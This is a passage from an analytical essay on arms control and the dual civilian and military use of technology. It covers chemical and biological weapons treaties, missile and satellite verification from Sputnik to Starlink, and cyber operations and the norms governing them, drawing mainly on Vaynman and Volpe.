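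*Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OPCW members restored those rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) calls this the first such destruction since 2014. The CWC had been in force in Syria throughout, so these steps reflect a change in the government's willingness to cooperate.

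### Why the biological talks collapsed

In 1994 BWC members set up a group to negotiate adding a protocol to the treaty. Under the draft, a new organization would have visited declared biological sites regularly and investigated suspicious ones. In early 2001 governments still disagreed about how intrusive the visits should be and about export controls, which some developing countries saw as a way to deny them technology.

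In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, so the rejection ended the talks.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How the treaty defines a violation | By purpose, with lists and quantities to guide inspectors | By purpose alone |
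| Routine inspection of industry | Yes | None |
| What a suspicious member can do | Demand an inspection of any site | Complain to the Security Council |
| Industry during the inspection talks | Mature and heavily regulated | Young and dependent on new research |
| Industry's position | Helped to write the rules | Opposed inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe think companies are much of the reason that the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty did not. A biotechnology company's value often lies in discoveries it has not yet published or patented, so it has more to lose from an inspector's visit than a company making industrial chemicals. This explanation is persuasive, but it exposes a weakness in their theory. They give the two technologies the same scores for distinguishability and integration, so the age of each industry and its experience of regulation must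 explain a difference that the scores cannot.

Washington was probably worried about more than commercial secrets. In September 2001 American newspapers revealed secret biodefence projects, including a small plant that government contractors had built from commercially available equipment to see whether an enemy could do the same. Inspectors might have found it hard to tell such a project from a violation.

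A civilian industry can therefore hide a weapons programme or help to expose one, depending largely on who may enter its buildings and what they may check. Biopreparat's medical work concealed its weapons work well because no outsider had a right to inspect its sites. Chemical companies' records and routines became useful evidence once the Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors access to them. The Syrian case shows that this access depends on a government declaring its sites, or on other governments being willing to demand a search.

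### The talks in 2026

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda after two decades. By the end of the group's ninth session in August 2026, delegates had provisionally settled most of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had nearly agreed on the paragraphs about verification, but these cover only what future discussions might include and would not create an inspectorate.

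Delegates still disagreed in August about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports. Much the same dispute divided them in 2001. The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026), and the group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

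Experts disagree about whether the BWC should copy the CWC's verification system. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that a stronger BWC would need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the CWC, although they doubt that governments will agree to them soon. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, questions whether a protocol with such measures is desirable. Lentzos suggests starting with voluntary visits, so that governments and laboratories can see what inspectors would learn before committing to a treaty.

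## Rockets and satellites

In the 1950s the United States planned to launch a research satellite first, so that other governments would find it harder to object when spy satellites followed. The Soviet Union also used science as cover, but for a more harmful purpose, when it hid a biological weapons programme behind medical research.

Long-range rockets were at first military-led by all four tests. Germany fired the V-2 at London and Antwerp in 1944, and after the war the American and Soviet armed forces developed its successors in secret. Soviet engineers designed the R-7 to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It first flew its full range in August 1957, and on 4 October a modified R-7 put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit.

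### Science first, spying second

American officers had been interested in satellites since 1946. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) reports that a panel of civilian scientists told the Pentagon in 1948 that a satellite was feasible but that nobody had shown it was worth the cost. President Eisenhower had a stronger reason to want one, because he feared a surprise attack and his government knew very little about Soviet forces.

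In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Eisenhower to start work at once on a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space", the principle that satellites may pass over any country, much as ships may cross the high seas. Around the same time, American scientists were asking for a research satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme planned for 1957–58. According to Hall, Killian considered a military observation satellite a "peripheral project" until Sputnik. Historians still argue about how much the wish to spy influenced the decision to support the scientists.

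Sputnik set the precedent for satellites flying over other countries. It crossed dozens of them, and no government made a serious protest. A few days later Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Soviets might have done the United States a good turn.

Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in July 1958. Eisenhower insisted on a civilian agency, which disappointed the Air Force. An open programme could compete for prestige and support the claim that America's purposes in space were peaceful, while spy satellites stayed secret. The National Security Council's draft policy *NSC 5918* (1959) called both for emphasising projects that might win a psychological advantage over the Soviets and for using reconnaissance satellites as soon as practicable.

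The civilian and military halves of the American space program shared hardware. NASA's first astronauts to reach orbit rode on modified Atlas missiles, and a launcher descended from the Thor missile was still flying in 2018. NASA was civilian in its leadership and openness, but it depended on rockets that the armed forces had paid for.

### Counting missiles from orbit

The first American spy satellites belonged to a programme called CORONA, which the CIA and the Air Force ran together. Officially they were research satellites named Discoverer. In August 1960, three months after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a CORONA satellite dropped a capsule of film that an aircraft caught in mid-air. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

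The pictures soon calmed American fears of a "missile gap". By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union began getting its own pictures in 1962 from Zenit, a satellite based on the capsule that had carried the first cosmonauts. Soviet diplomats had called space reconnaissance illegal, but they dropped the objection in 1963, once Zenit was working.

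Early transparency was one-sided, which may have been dangerous. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev now knew that the Americans had seen through his boasts, and some historians think this contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba. Once both sides had satellites, each could check the other's missile bases without asking permission. This secret military technology left the two governments better informed about each other, although they told their own citizens very little.

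### Why the missile freeze failed

Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of rockets and space technology at 1970. After that, military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart, while military and civilian satellites became harder to distinguish.

| Technology | Military use easy to tell apart? | Spread of use | What the superpowers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | No | Niche | Nothing; the 1964 freeze failed |
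| Long-range rockets from 1970 | Yes | Niche | Limits on strategic missiles |
| Space technology, 1957–1970 | Yes | Niche | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| Space technology from 1970 | No | Wide | No limits on anti-satellite weapons |

In January 1964 President Johnson (1964), in *Radio and Television Remarks on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, suggested freezing the numbers and kinds of strategic bombers, missiles and missile defences. The plan had to deal with space launchers as well, because a country could stockpile them and later use them as missiles. Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968), in *Arms Control Agreements*, describe how it would have worked:

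1. Each government would say how many space rockets it planned to build, but not what they would carry.
2. It would announce the time and place of every space launch.
3. Foreign observers would see the rocket before it left the ground.
4. The observers would stay through the countdown. One of them would sit in the control bunker and watch by periscope and closed-circuit television, to make sure that nobody added anything at the last moment.

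The worry was reasonable, because by 1967 the two countries had put more than 400 vehicles into orbit, and any of those launches could have tested a part for a new missile. But Wainhouse and colleagues concede that without data from inside the rocket, even a skilled observer could confirm only that the rocket looked like others of its type.

In July 1964, Philip Noel-Baker asked the British government how the talks were going. A minister replied that there had been no progress because the Russians would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964). In March, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had said of inspecting closed nuclear plants that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The proposed freeze would not have destroyed any weapons, so the same policy would have ruled out inspecting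 it.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure largely to the similarity between missiles and space launchers. A 1962 American intelligence estimate said that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites, and quoted a Soviet scientist who denied any distinction between military and civilian space projects. American satellites could find the launch sites but could not show which programme a rocket belonged to.

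The Soviet Union also had reason to reject a freeze, which would have made the large American lead in missiles permanent just as the Soviets expected to catch up. American officials had private doubts too, because inspectors at American factories might learn about warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. The similarity between civilian and military rockets made an agreement hard to verify, but it is not clear that either government would have accepted one that was easier to verify.

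### Silos and launch pads

By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles looked and behaved differently. Space launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads. They burned liquid fuel, which crews pumped in at the pad, and stood in the open for days while engineers waited for good weather. Missiles had to survive an attack and leave at short notice, so militaries put them in hardened silos at remote sites and, later, on special trucks. Many newer missiles used solid fuel, so they needed no fuelling before launch.

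The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers in May 1972. The United States no longer asked for inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

Some scholars credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets themselves had changed, and point to a 1971 American estimate that attributed the difference to the design of Soviet space launchers and their separate facilities. The evidence supports their account of how analysts told the rockets apart, but silos were useful to the negotiators only because satellites could photograph them. The negotiators had also chosen something easier to count. The 1964 plan would have tracked rockets through factories and tests, while SALT limited silos, which took a long time to dig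 and could not be moved.

The Soviet Union was also catching up in missiles by then, so the change in rockets removed one obstacle while parity was removing another. The case therefore cannot show how much distinguishability achieved alone.

The difference between satellite launchers and missiles is less clear in some newer programmes. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and in 2022 Iran tested a satellite rocket with a solid-fuel motor. Turning a satellite launcher into a long-range missile still takes considerable work, and observers have so far been able to tell the launches apart. But these programmes give a suspicious rival more reason to think the worst of a civilian launch than the American and Soviet programmes did after 1970.

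### Bombs in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty, signed in January 1967, forbids putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. It also bars weapons tests and military bases on the Moon. It does not ban spy satellites or conventional weapons in orbit, and it does not provide for inspections of satellites or launches.

American officials thought their own intelligence was good enough. Each satellite in the 1960s could do only a few things, and observers could usually tell what those were from its orbit and radio signals. A spy satellite, for example, normally passed over the poles, so the Earth's rotation brought new territory into view. An American analyst showed in 1969 that someone with only public information could identify most Soviet satellites. A 1966 American study had concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme of orbiting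 bombs.

The United States considered inspecting launches, but feared that the Soviet Union would then ask to inspect American spy satellites before launch. This was the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, but American officials could avoid it because they thought they could detect serious cheating without inspections.

The treaty was also easy to accept because neither side expected to give up much. Ground-based missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply and reliably than satellites. American officials thought a bomb in orbit would have mainly a psychological effect, which it could not have if it were kept secret.

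Uses of space in the 1960s were also harder to distinguish than a score of "high" suggests. The US Air Force was planning a Manned Orbiting Laboratory, meant mainly for photography. In December 1965 Dobrynin charged that the United States would use it to develop ways of dropping nuclear weapons from orbit, even though President Johnson had already given assurances that it was peaceful. The NRO (2015), the agency that runs American spy satellites, later released a memo recording Dobrynin's charge.

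In November 1967, a month after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that certain Soviet tests were probably for a nuclear weapon that would travel partway around the Earth before dropping on its target, though they might be for a spacecraft. He did not call this a violation, because the weapon would not complete an orbit. Both governments could tolerate such doubts about each other as long as their ground-based missiles mattered far more.

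### The Space Shuttle and anti-satellite weapons

During the 1970s satellites began to guide ships, aircraft and weapons as well as watch missile bases, and companies came to depend on them for communications and surveying. Spacecraft also became able to meet and dock. A vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and a station with a civilian crew can carry military instruments. In a 1982 assessment, the CIA expected the planned Soviet space station, later called Mir, to provide cover for research on tracking submarines and attacking satellites.

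Soviet analysts worried about the Space Shuttle, a reusable American spacecraft that first flew in 1981. Some feared that it could swoop down and drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, or seize or destroy Soviet satellites. The bombing theory was far-fetched, but the Air Force had influenced the size of the cargo bay, and the Shuttle flew about ten missions for the Defense Department. NASA's civilian status therefore did little to reassure Moscow about the Shuttle.

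The superpowers tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons:

- **1978–79.** President Jimmy Carter wanted a ban that each side could check. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle. The Americans answered that they would never use it as a weapon, but could not work out how to prove this. They suspected in turn that the Soviets would hide weapons on ordinary satellites.
- **1981–82.** The Soviet Union proposed a ban on weapons in orbit. The Reagan administration refused, giving the difficulty of verification as its reason.
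- **1987–89.** American officials said that a ban would need inspectors on the ground, but were unwilling to let Soviet inspectors examine American satellites.

In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said it was "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons because some spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites. Soviet spacecraft regularly practised docking, and engineers could use this as cover to develop one that moved into a satellite's path or exploded beside it. The administration also said that inspection would require letting Soviet inspectors examine any American spacecraft that their government accused of being a weapon. This might reveal secrets about the satellites American forces relied on and could disrupt civilian uses of space.

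Vaynman and Volpe take this as strong support for their "dead zone", in which states need close inspection but cannot safely allow it. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so the bad relations that followed the invasion, the usual rival explanation, cannot explain why they stalled. The same governments also signed a second SALT treaty on missiles in June 1979, and in the late 1980s they accepted intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles while making no progress on satellites.

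Reagan's policy weakens the argument somewhat. From 1983 he wanted missile defences that might include weapons in space, so the 1984 report came from a government with a motive to find a ban unworkable. The report's technical argument could still be correct, but the report does not show what a government that wanted a ban would have accepted.

Anti-satellite tests were easier to limit than the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union stopped testing its anti-satellite weapon in space after 1982 and announced a moratorium in 1983. The United States destroyed one of its own old satellites in September 1985, and Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space. Neither step limited what a spacecraft could secretly do, but each side could see whether the other was refraining from tests, because a collision in orbit leaves debris that other countries can track.

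### Working together in orbit

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two crews visited each other over two days. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had agreed to the flight in May 1972, the same week the two countries signed the SALT arms limits. To join the spacecraft safely, engineers had to exchange details that the Soviet Union normally kept secret, including an account of the accident that had killed three cosmonauts in 1971. American astronauts trained near Moscow and saw the Soviet launch site at Baikonur.

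The Apollo-Soyuz flight built the same practical trust that airlines and accident investigators had built, but that trust did not spread to military matters, as the talks on anti-satellite weapons soon showed. The flight was more a result of détente than a cause of it. Plans for further joint flights faded, and in 1982 the United States let its space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in protest at martial law in Poland.

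The International Space Station has lasted much longer. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that wanted missiles. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000. The Russian section has engines that raise the station's orbit, and the American section supplies much of the electricity, so neither country can easily run the station alone.

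After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. When Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that American astronauts use a trampoline to get there, they could reach the station only in Russian spacecraft.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American company SpaceX was also carrying crews to the International Space Station, so the United States depended less on Russia. Rogozin, by then the head of Russia's space agency, hinted that without Russian engines the station might fall on America or Europe. In July three cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of Russian-backed separatists, and NASA rebuked them. That month the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and the exchanges continued. Russia later committed to staying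 in the station program until 2028.

The International Space Station kept American and Russian engineers and controllers talking during the worst crisis between their countries in decades. But there is no sign that it restrained Russia in Ukraine, and cooperation survived partly because ending it would have endangered both crews.

The United States took the opposite course with China. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in annual spending laws, has barred NASA from working directly with China's government or companies unless Congress approves or the FBI certifies that the work poses no security risk. Supporters cite technology theft and the army's role in China's astronaut programme. That programme, unlike NASA, is military-led when judged by who controls it.

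The ban did not stop China from completing its own space station in 2022. The restrictions have probably kept some technology from leaking, but they have also denied American officials the kind of access that Apollo–Soyuz gave them. Some cooperation still takes place, and in 2025 China agreed to lend Moon samples to two American universities. That October, a NASA official said that China's space agency had contacted NASA for the first time to offer to move a satellite to avoid a possible collision, a kind of warning that helps both sides and reveals almost nothing.

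### GPS: a military system that everyone uses

The US Defense Department launched the first satellite of the Global Positioning System in 1978 to guide its own forces. President Reagan promised the signal to civilians after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. At first the Pentagon deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. It temporarily stopped doing this during the 1991 Gulf War because American troops were short of military receivers and were using civilian ones. President Clinton ended the practice permanently in May 2000.

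Airlines, farmers, banks and telephone networks all came to rely on GPS, but this civilian use did not make rivals trust the American government to leave it on. Russia kept its own system, GLONASS, and China finished BeiDou in 2020. The European Union also built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its members are American allies. The US military still controlled GPS, and other governments planned for a time when their interests might differ from those of the United States.

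### Pictures for sale

Until the 1980s, governments had almost exclusive access to satellite pictures. In 1986 civilian satellites photographed the damaged nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, which made it harder for the Soviet government to conceal the accident. From 1999, companies sold pictures sharp enough to show individual vehicles.

In November 2021 the American company Maxar released satellite pictures of Russian armoured units gathering near Yelnya, in western Russia. On 15 February 2022 Russia said some of its troops were going home, but pictures from the same days showed new field hospitals and a pontoon bridge across a river in Belarus, close to the Ukrainian border. Early on 24 February researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on the road from Belgorod to Ukraine, where a commercial radar image had shown a Russian column. The invasion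 began soon afterwards.

Satellite pictures made Russia's buildup before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine much easier to see than its mobilization in July 1914, which Berlin took a day or two to confirm. The pictures did not prevent the war. They showed that Russia could attack and that its claim to be withdrawing was false, but they could not prove what President Putin had decided. Russia was also not rushing to match a rival's mobilization, so better information could not calm it. The pictures did make it harder for Russia to stage a pretext, and probably helped Western governments respond together once the war had started.

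Private ownership also does not guarantee that satellite images stay available. In 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the war there. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to images that Maxar supplied through a US government system, then restored access within days. Commercial imagery is only partly civilian-led if the test is who decides who may have the images.

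### Starlink and the warning from Russia

An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the network of Viasat, an American satellite company whose customers included the Ukrainian army. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for help. SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine, and terminals soon began to arrive. Hospitals and families used them, and so did soldiers directing artillery and drones.

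SpaceX designed Starlink for civilian customers, but it became a military network within days because soldiers needed only the same small dishes that households used. An outsider watching the satellites could not tell military customers from civilian ones.

The company's owner also made decisions that normally belong to governments. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships, saying this would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His refusal may have prevented an escalation, but neither government could have predicted it or held him to the same decision in the next crisis. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, which returned some control to the state. Russian troops also obtained terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to limit service there to registered terminals, and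 Russian units lost their connections.

In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites might be a legitimate target for retaliation. The United States answered that it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure. Russia has jammed Starlink's signals, but there is no public evidence that it has physically attacked a commercial satellite.

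Starlink can both strengthen and weaken crisis stability. By the end of 2025 it had more than 9,000 satellites, so destroying a few would achieve little, and a rival gains less by striking first than it would against a handful of large military satellites. But the network also serves armies and civilians in many countries, so an attack large enough to disable it could harm governments that had no part in the war and draw them in. SpaceX also builds satellites for the US National Reconnaissance Office, which gives Russia and China another reason to treat the whole company as part of the American armed forces.

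### Fewer rules, more satellites

Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021. The debris forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter in their spacecraft. China had carried out a similar test in 2007. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct such tests, and more than 30 other countries have since made the same promise, but Russia and China have not. The pledge follows the pattern of the 1980s because it covers tests that other countries can observe.

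Limits on anti-satellite weapons are no closer. In 2018 and 2019 a British-led project tested a net and then a harpoon for collecting space debris, and either could also catch a working satellite. Vaynman and Volpe add that commercial competition has made governments less willing to let foreigners examine their satellites.

Even the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has come under strain. In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Putin denied. They linked the project to a satellite Russia had launched two years earlier into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics, but American officials replied that the orbit did not fit that explanation. In April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. American analysts thought in 1966 that such a programme would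 be very hard to hide, but that now looks less certain.

In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid them, because they are not weapons of mass destruction. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed alongside the SALT limits in 1972, did forbid them, but it ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. New START barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles. That ban lapsed with the treaty in February 2026, although the two countries now depend on those satellites more than they did when inspectors could visit the bases.

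## The internet and cyber operations

The US Defense Department paid for both GPS and the network that became the internet. It kept control of GPS but gave up the network, which companies were running by 1995. Governments then used the commercial internet to spy on and sabotage each other. The internet is therefore a civilian-led technology that armed forces and intelligence agencies have used in secret.

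### How companies came to run the network

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency connected the first computers on ARPANET in October 1969 so that researchers at different sites could share expensive machines. Judged by who paid for it, ARPANET was military-led. But most of the early sites were universities, and the engineers who designed the network published how it worked.

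In 1983 ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, the rules computers still use to exchange data over the internet, and the Defense Department began moving its operational traffic to a separate network. A few years later the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, built a faster network for universities. The foundation allowed only research and education traffic on it, so companies built their own networks. ARPANET closed in 1990. In April 1995 the foundation shut down its main network because companies could now carry the traffic.

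No single body runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which began in 1986 as a meeting of 21 researchers, writes most of the technical standards. Anyone can take part, nobody formally votes, and companies follow the standards because their equipment would not connect otherwise. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organization in California, has coordinated internet addresses since 1998. The US Commerce Department supervised it until 2016. Russia and China wanted governments to have more say, preferably through a UN agency.

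Rivals gained a great deal from joining the internet. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, Soviet programmers used a new link through Finland to send news abroad. China got its first full connection in April 1994, over a line from the American company Sprint. Chinese companies later sold network equipment around the world, and engineers from one of them, Huawei, became regular authors of internet standards.

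Computer emergency response teams are the internet's nearest equivalent to air accident investigators. The Pentagon paid for the first one in 1988, after a student's self-copying program had disabled thousands of computers. Teams in different countries now warn each other about viruses and software flaws. Politics has damaged this cooperation. The teams' main international association suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. Politics has done less damage to the basic network. When Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russian web addresses in February 2022, ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

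### Why an intrusion is hard to interpret

TCP/IP's designers did not build it to be secure, and Vaynman and Volpe date the opportunity for cyber weapons from ARPANET. A hacker who wants to enter a protected network studies it, finds a flaw, uses the flaw to get in and sets up a way to return. A spy then copies files, while a saboteur plants code that can damage the system on command. Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, treat spying and attack as different activities but accept that an attacker needs the same access as a spy. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may therefore be unable to tell whether the intruder plans to spy or attack, and the intruder's own government may not have decided yet.

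An inspector who found hacking software on a government computer would also learn almost nothing about its purpose, because attackers and defenders both use such tools. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weak points. Clients also pay testers to break into their systems with permission, and by 2021 this market was worth between $1 billion and $2 billion a year.

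Governments also have a strong reason to keep inspectors away. As War on the Rocks points out, a hacking method often loses its value once a rival knows about it, because the rival can repair the flaw it exploits. Russia and the United States could let each other count covered warheads without making the warheads useless, but nobody has found a comparable way to inspect hacking tools.

Companies own many of the cables, power stations and telephone networks that hackers target, so a government often learns of an intrusion only if a company notices and reports it. Hackers also route their traffic through other people's equipment, so an attack can appear to come from a home router in the victim's country.

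Attribution, or establishing who was responsible for a cyberattack, can take months. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and caused about $10 billion of damage to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. It reportedly used a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Seven governments jointly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions the following month. Lonergan and Lonergan think such delays can be useful because they give leaders time to calm down.

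Defensive operations can look threatening too. In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted a strategy of entering rivals' networks to stop attacks before they reached American networks. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, warn that China and Russia will see this as pre-emption and may start treating every intrusion as preparation for an attack.

### Stuxnet, Snowden and Volt Typhoon

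Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. The program had infected the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges by making them spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. IAEA inspectors had noticed that Iran was replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, but they did not know why. Journalists traced the operation to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it.

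Two years later hackers, probably Iranian, wiped 30,000 hard drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The Saudi government did almost nothing in response, according to a review by Joe Burton in Choucri, Burton and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume XI, No. 7*.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. They showed that the NSA was collecting data from American internet companies, and later reports said it had tapped links between Google's data centres and broken into Huawei's servers. The first stories appeared the same week President Obama met Xi Jinping in California and complained about Chinese hacking.

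One of the leaked documents was a presidential directive of October 2012 that ordered officials to list possible foreign targets for cyber attacks. According to Valeriano and Jensen, it also required several agencies to review an operation and weigh its risks, and was meant to keep the effects limited and nonlethal. A foreign government could have read the directive as evidence of either aggression or restraint.

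In May 2023 Microsoft and several Western governments said that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of infrastructure companies in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam has large American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. The hackers mostly used software already on the victims' computers, which made them hard to detect. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some for at least five years.

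The agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war. They inferred this largely from the targets, since a water company holds little information that a foreign government would want. This evidence is good but indirect. China denied involvement and accused the United States of inventing the story. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If the report is right, China used the intrusions partly as a threat, but did not communicate that threat until more than a year after the intrusions were exposed.

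### What governments have agreed

American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban on cyber weapons in 1996. Russia then repeatedly proposed a treaty at the United Nations, and the United States opposed it each time, according to Vaynman and Volpe. American officials thought a ban would be impossible to verify. They also suspected that Russia's broad idea of "information security" would be used to justify censorship.

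The two countries did agree to communicate better. In June 2013 they announced a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin for cyber incidents, within the existing nuclear hotline system. They also arranged for their emergency response teams to exchange technical warnings, and for officials to send urgent questions through the centres that already handled notices about missile launches.

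The Obama administration reportedly used those centres on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The channel was fast, but it was designed to clear up misunderstandings, and American intelligence agencies had already publicly accused Russia of deliberately hacking the Democratic Party.

The September 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi was narrower. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and was threatening sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

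Chinese theft apparently fell, but the agreement may not have been the main cause. In 2016 the American security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were working in or for China. Their successful break-ins had dropped from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Xi was reorganizing the army at the time. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, and hackers may have become better at hiding. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

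Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations in July 2015. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Another protects emergency response teams. The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

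The norm on infrastructure covers damage, so a government can argue that it allows hackers to enter a power company's network and wait, as Volt Typhoon did. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021, but they remain voluntary and have no verification mechanism.

In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. They planned for it to begin in 2026, meet every year and hold a review conference every five years. It decides by consensus, so Russia, China and the United States can each block a decision. More than 100 governments have also listed officials in a UN directory for other governments to contact about a cyberattack. Like the 1985 agreement between air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, the directory helps people reach each other without limiting what their governments do.

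### How often states retaliate

Many officials think hacking could lead to war. President Joe Biden said in 2021 that if the United States ended up in a "real shooting war" with a major power, the cause would probably be a serious cyber breach. In 2017 American intelligence and military leaders told the Senate that two countries with cyber weapons would each have an incentive to strike first in a crisis.

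So far the public record gives little support to these fears. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, searched news stories, books and official testimony for hacking between 126 pairs of rival states. They found it in only 20 pairs, with 111 incidents that they grouped into 45 disputes. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, they reported that most kinds of incident had no statistically significant effect on relations between the rivals. The exception was flooding a website with traffic until it stops working, which harmed relations despite doing little damage, possibly because the public notices it.

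Their total is almost certainly too low. Paul Diehl, another reviewer in Choucri and colleagues, contrasts it with a study that found 160 successful attacks a week on American companies alone in 2014. Governments probably didn't carry out most of those attacks, but Diehl thinks news reports omit many failed attacks and give too much weight to Western countries. The undercount would weaken the case that states show restraint if it left out serious attempts that defenders stopped, but not if it left out only minor incidents.

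Valeriano and Jensen use a later version of the data, with 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016.

| Outcome | Operations |
|---|---|
| All operations | 272 |
| The victim responded by hacking within a year | 89 (33%) |
| That response was low-level, such as defacing a website | 54 |
| The target made even a temporary concession | 11 (4%) |

Most of the stronger responses were American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly entered US networks. Every concession also involved other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats, so hacking appears to be a weak tool for coercion, and it rarely seems to cause escalation. The table leaves out responses outside cyberspace, but Lonergan and Lonergan say no government has answered a cyber attack with military force. A possible exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a Hamas hacking unit's building in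 Gaza, although the two sides were already exchanging fire.

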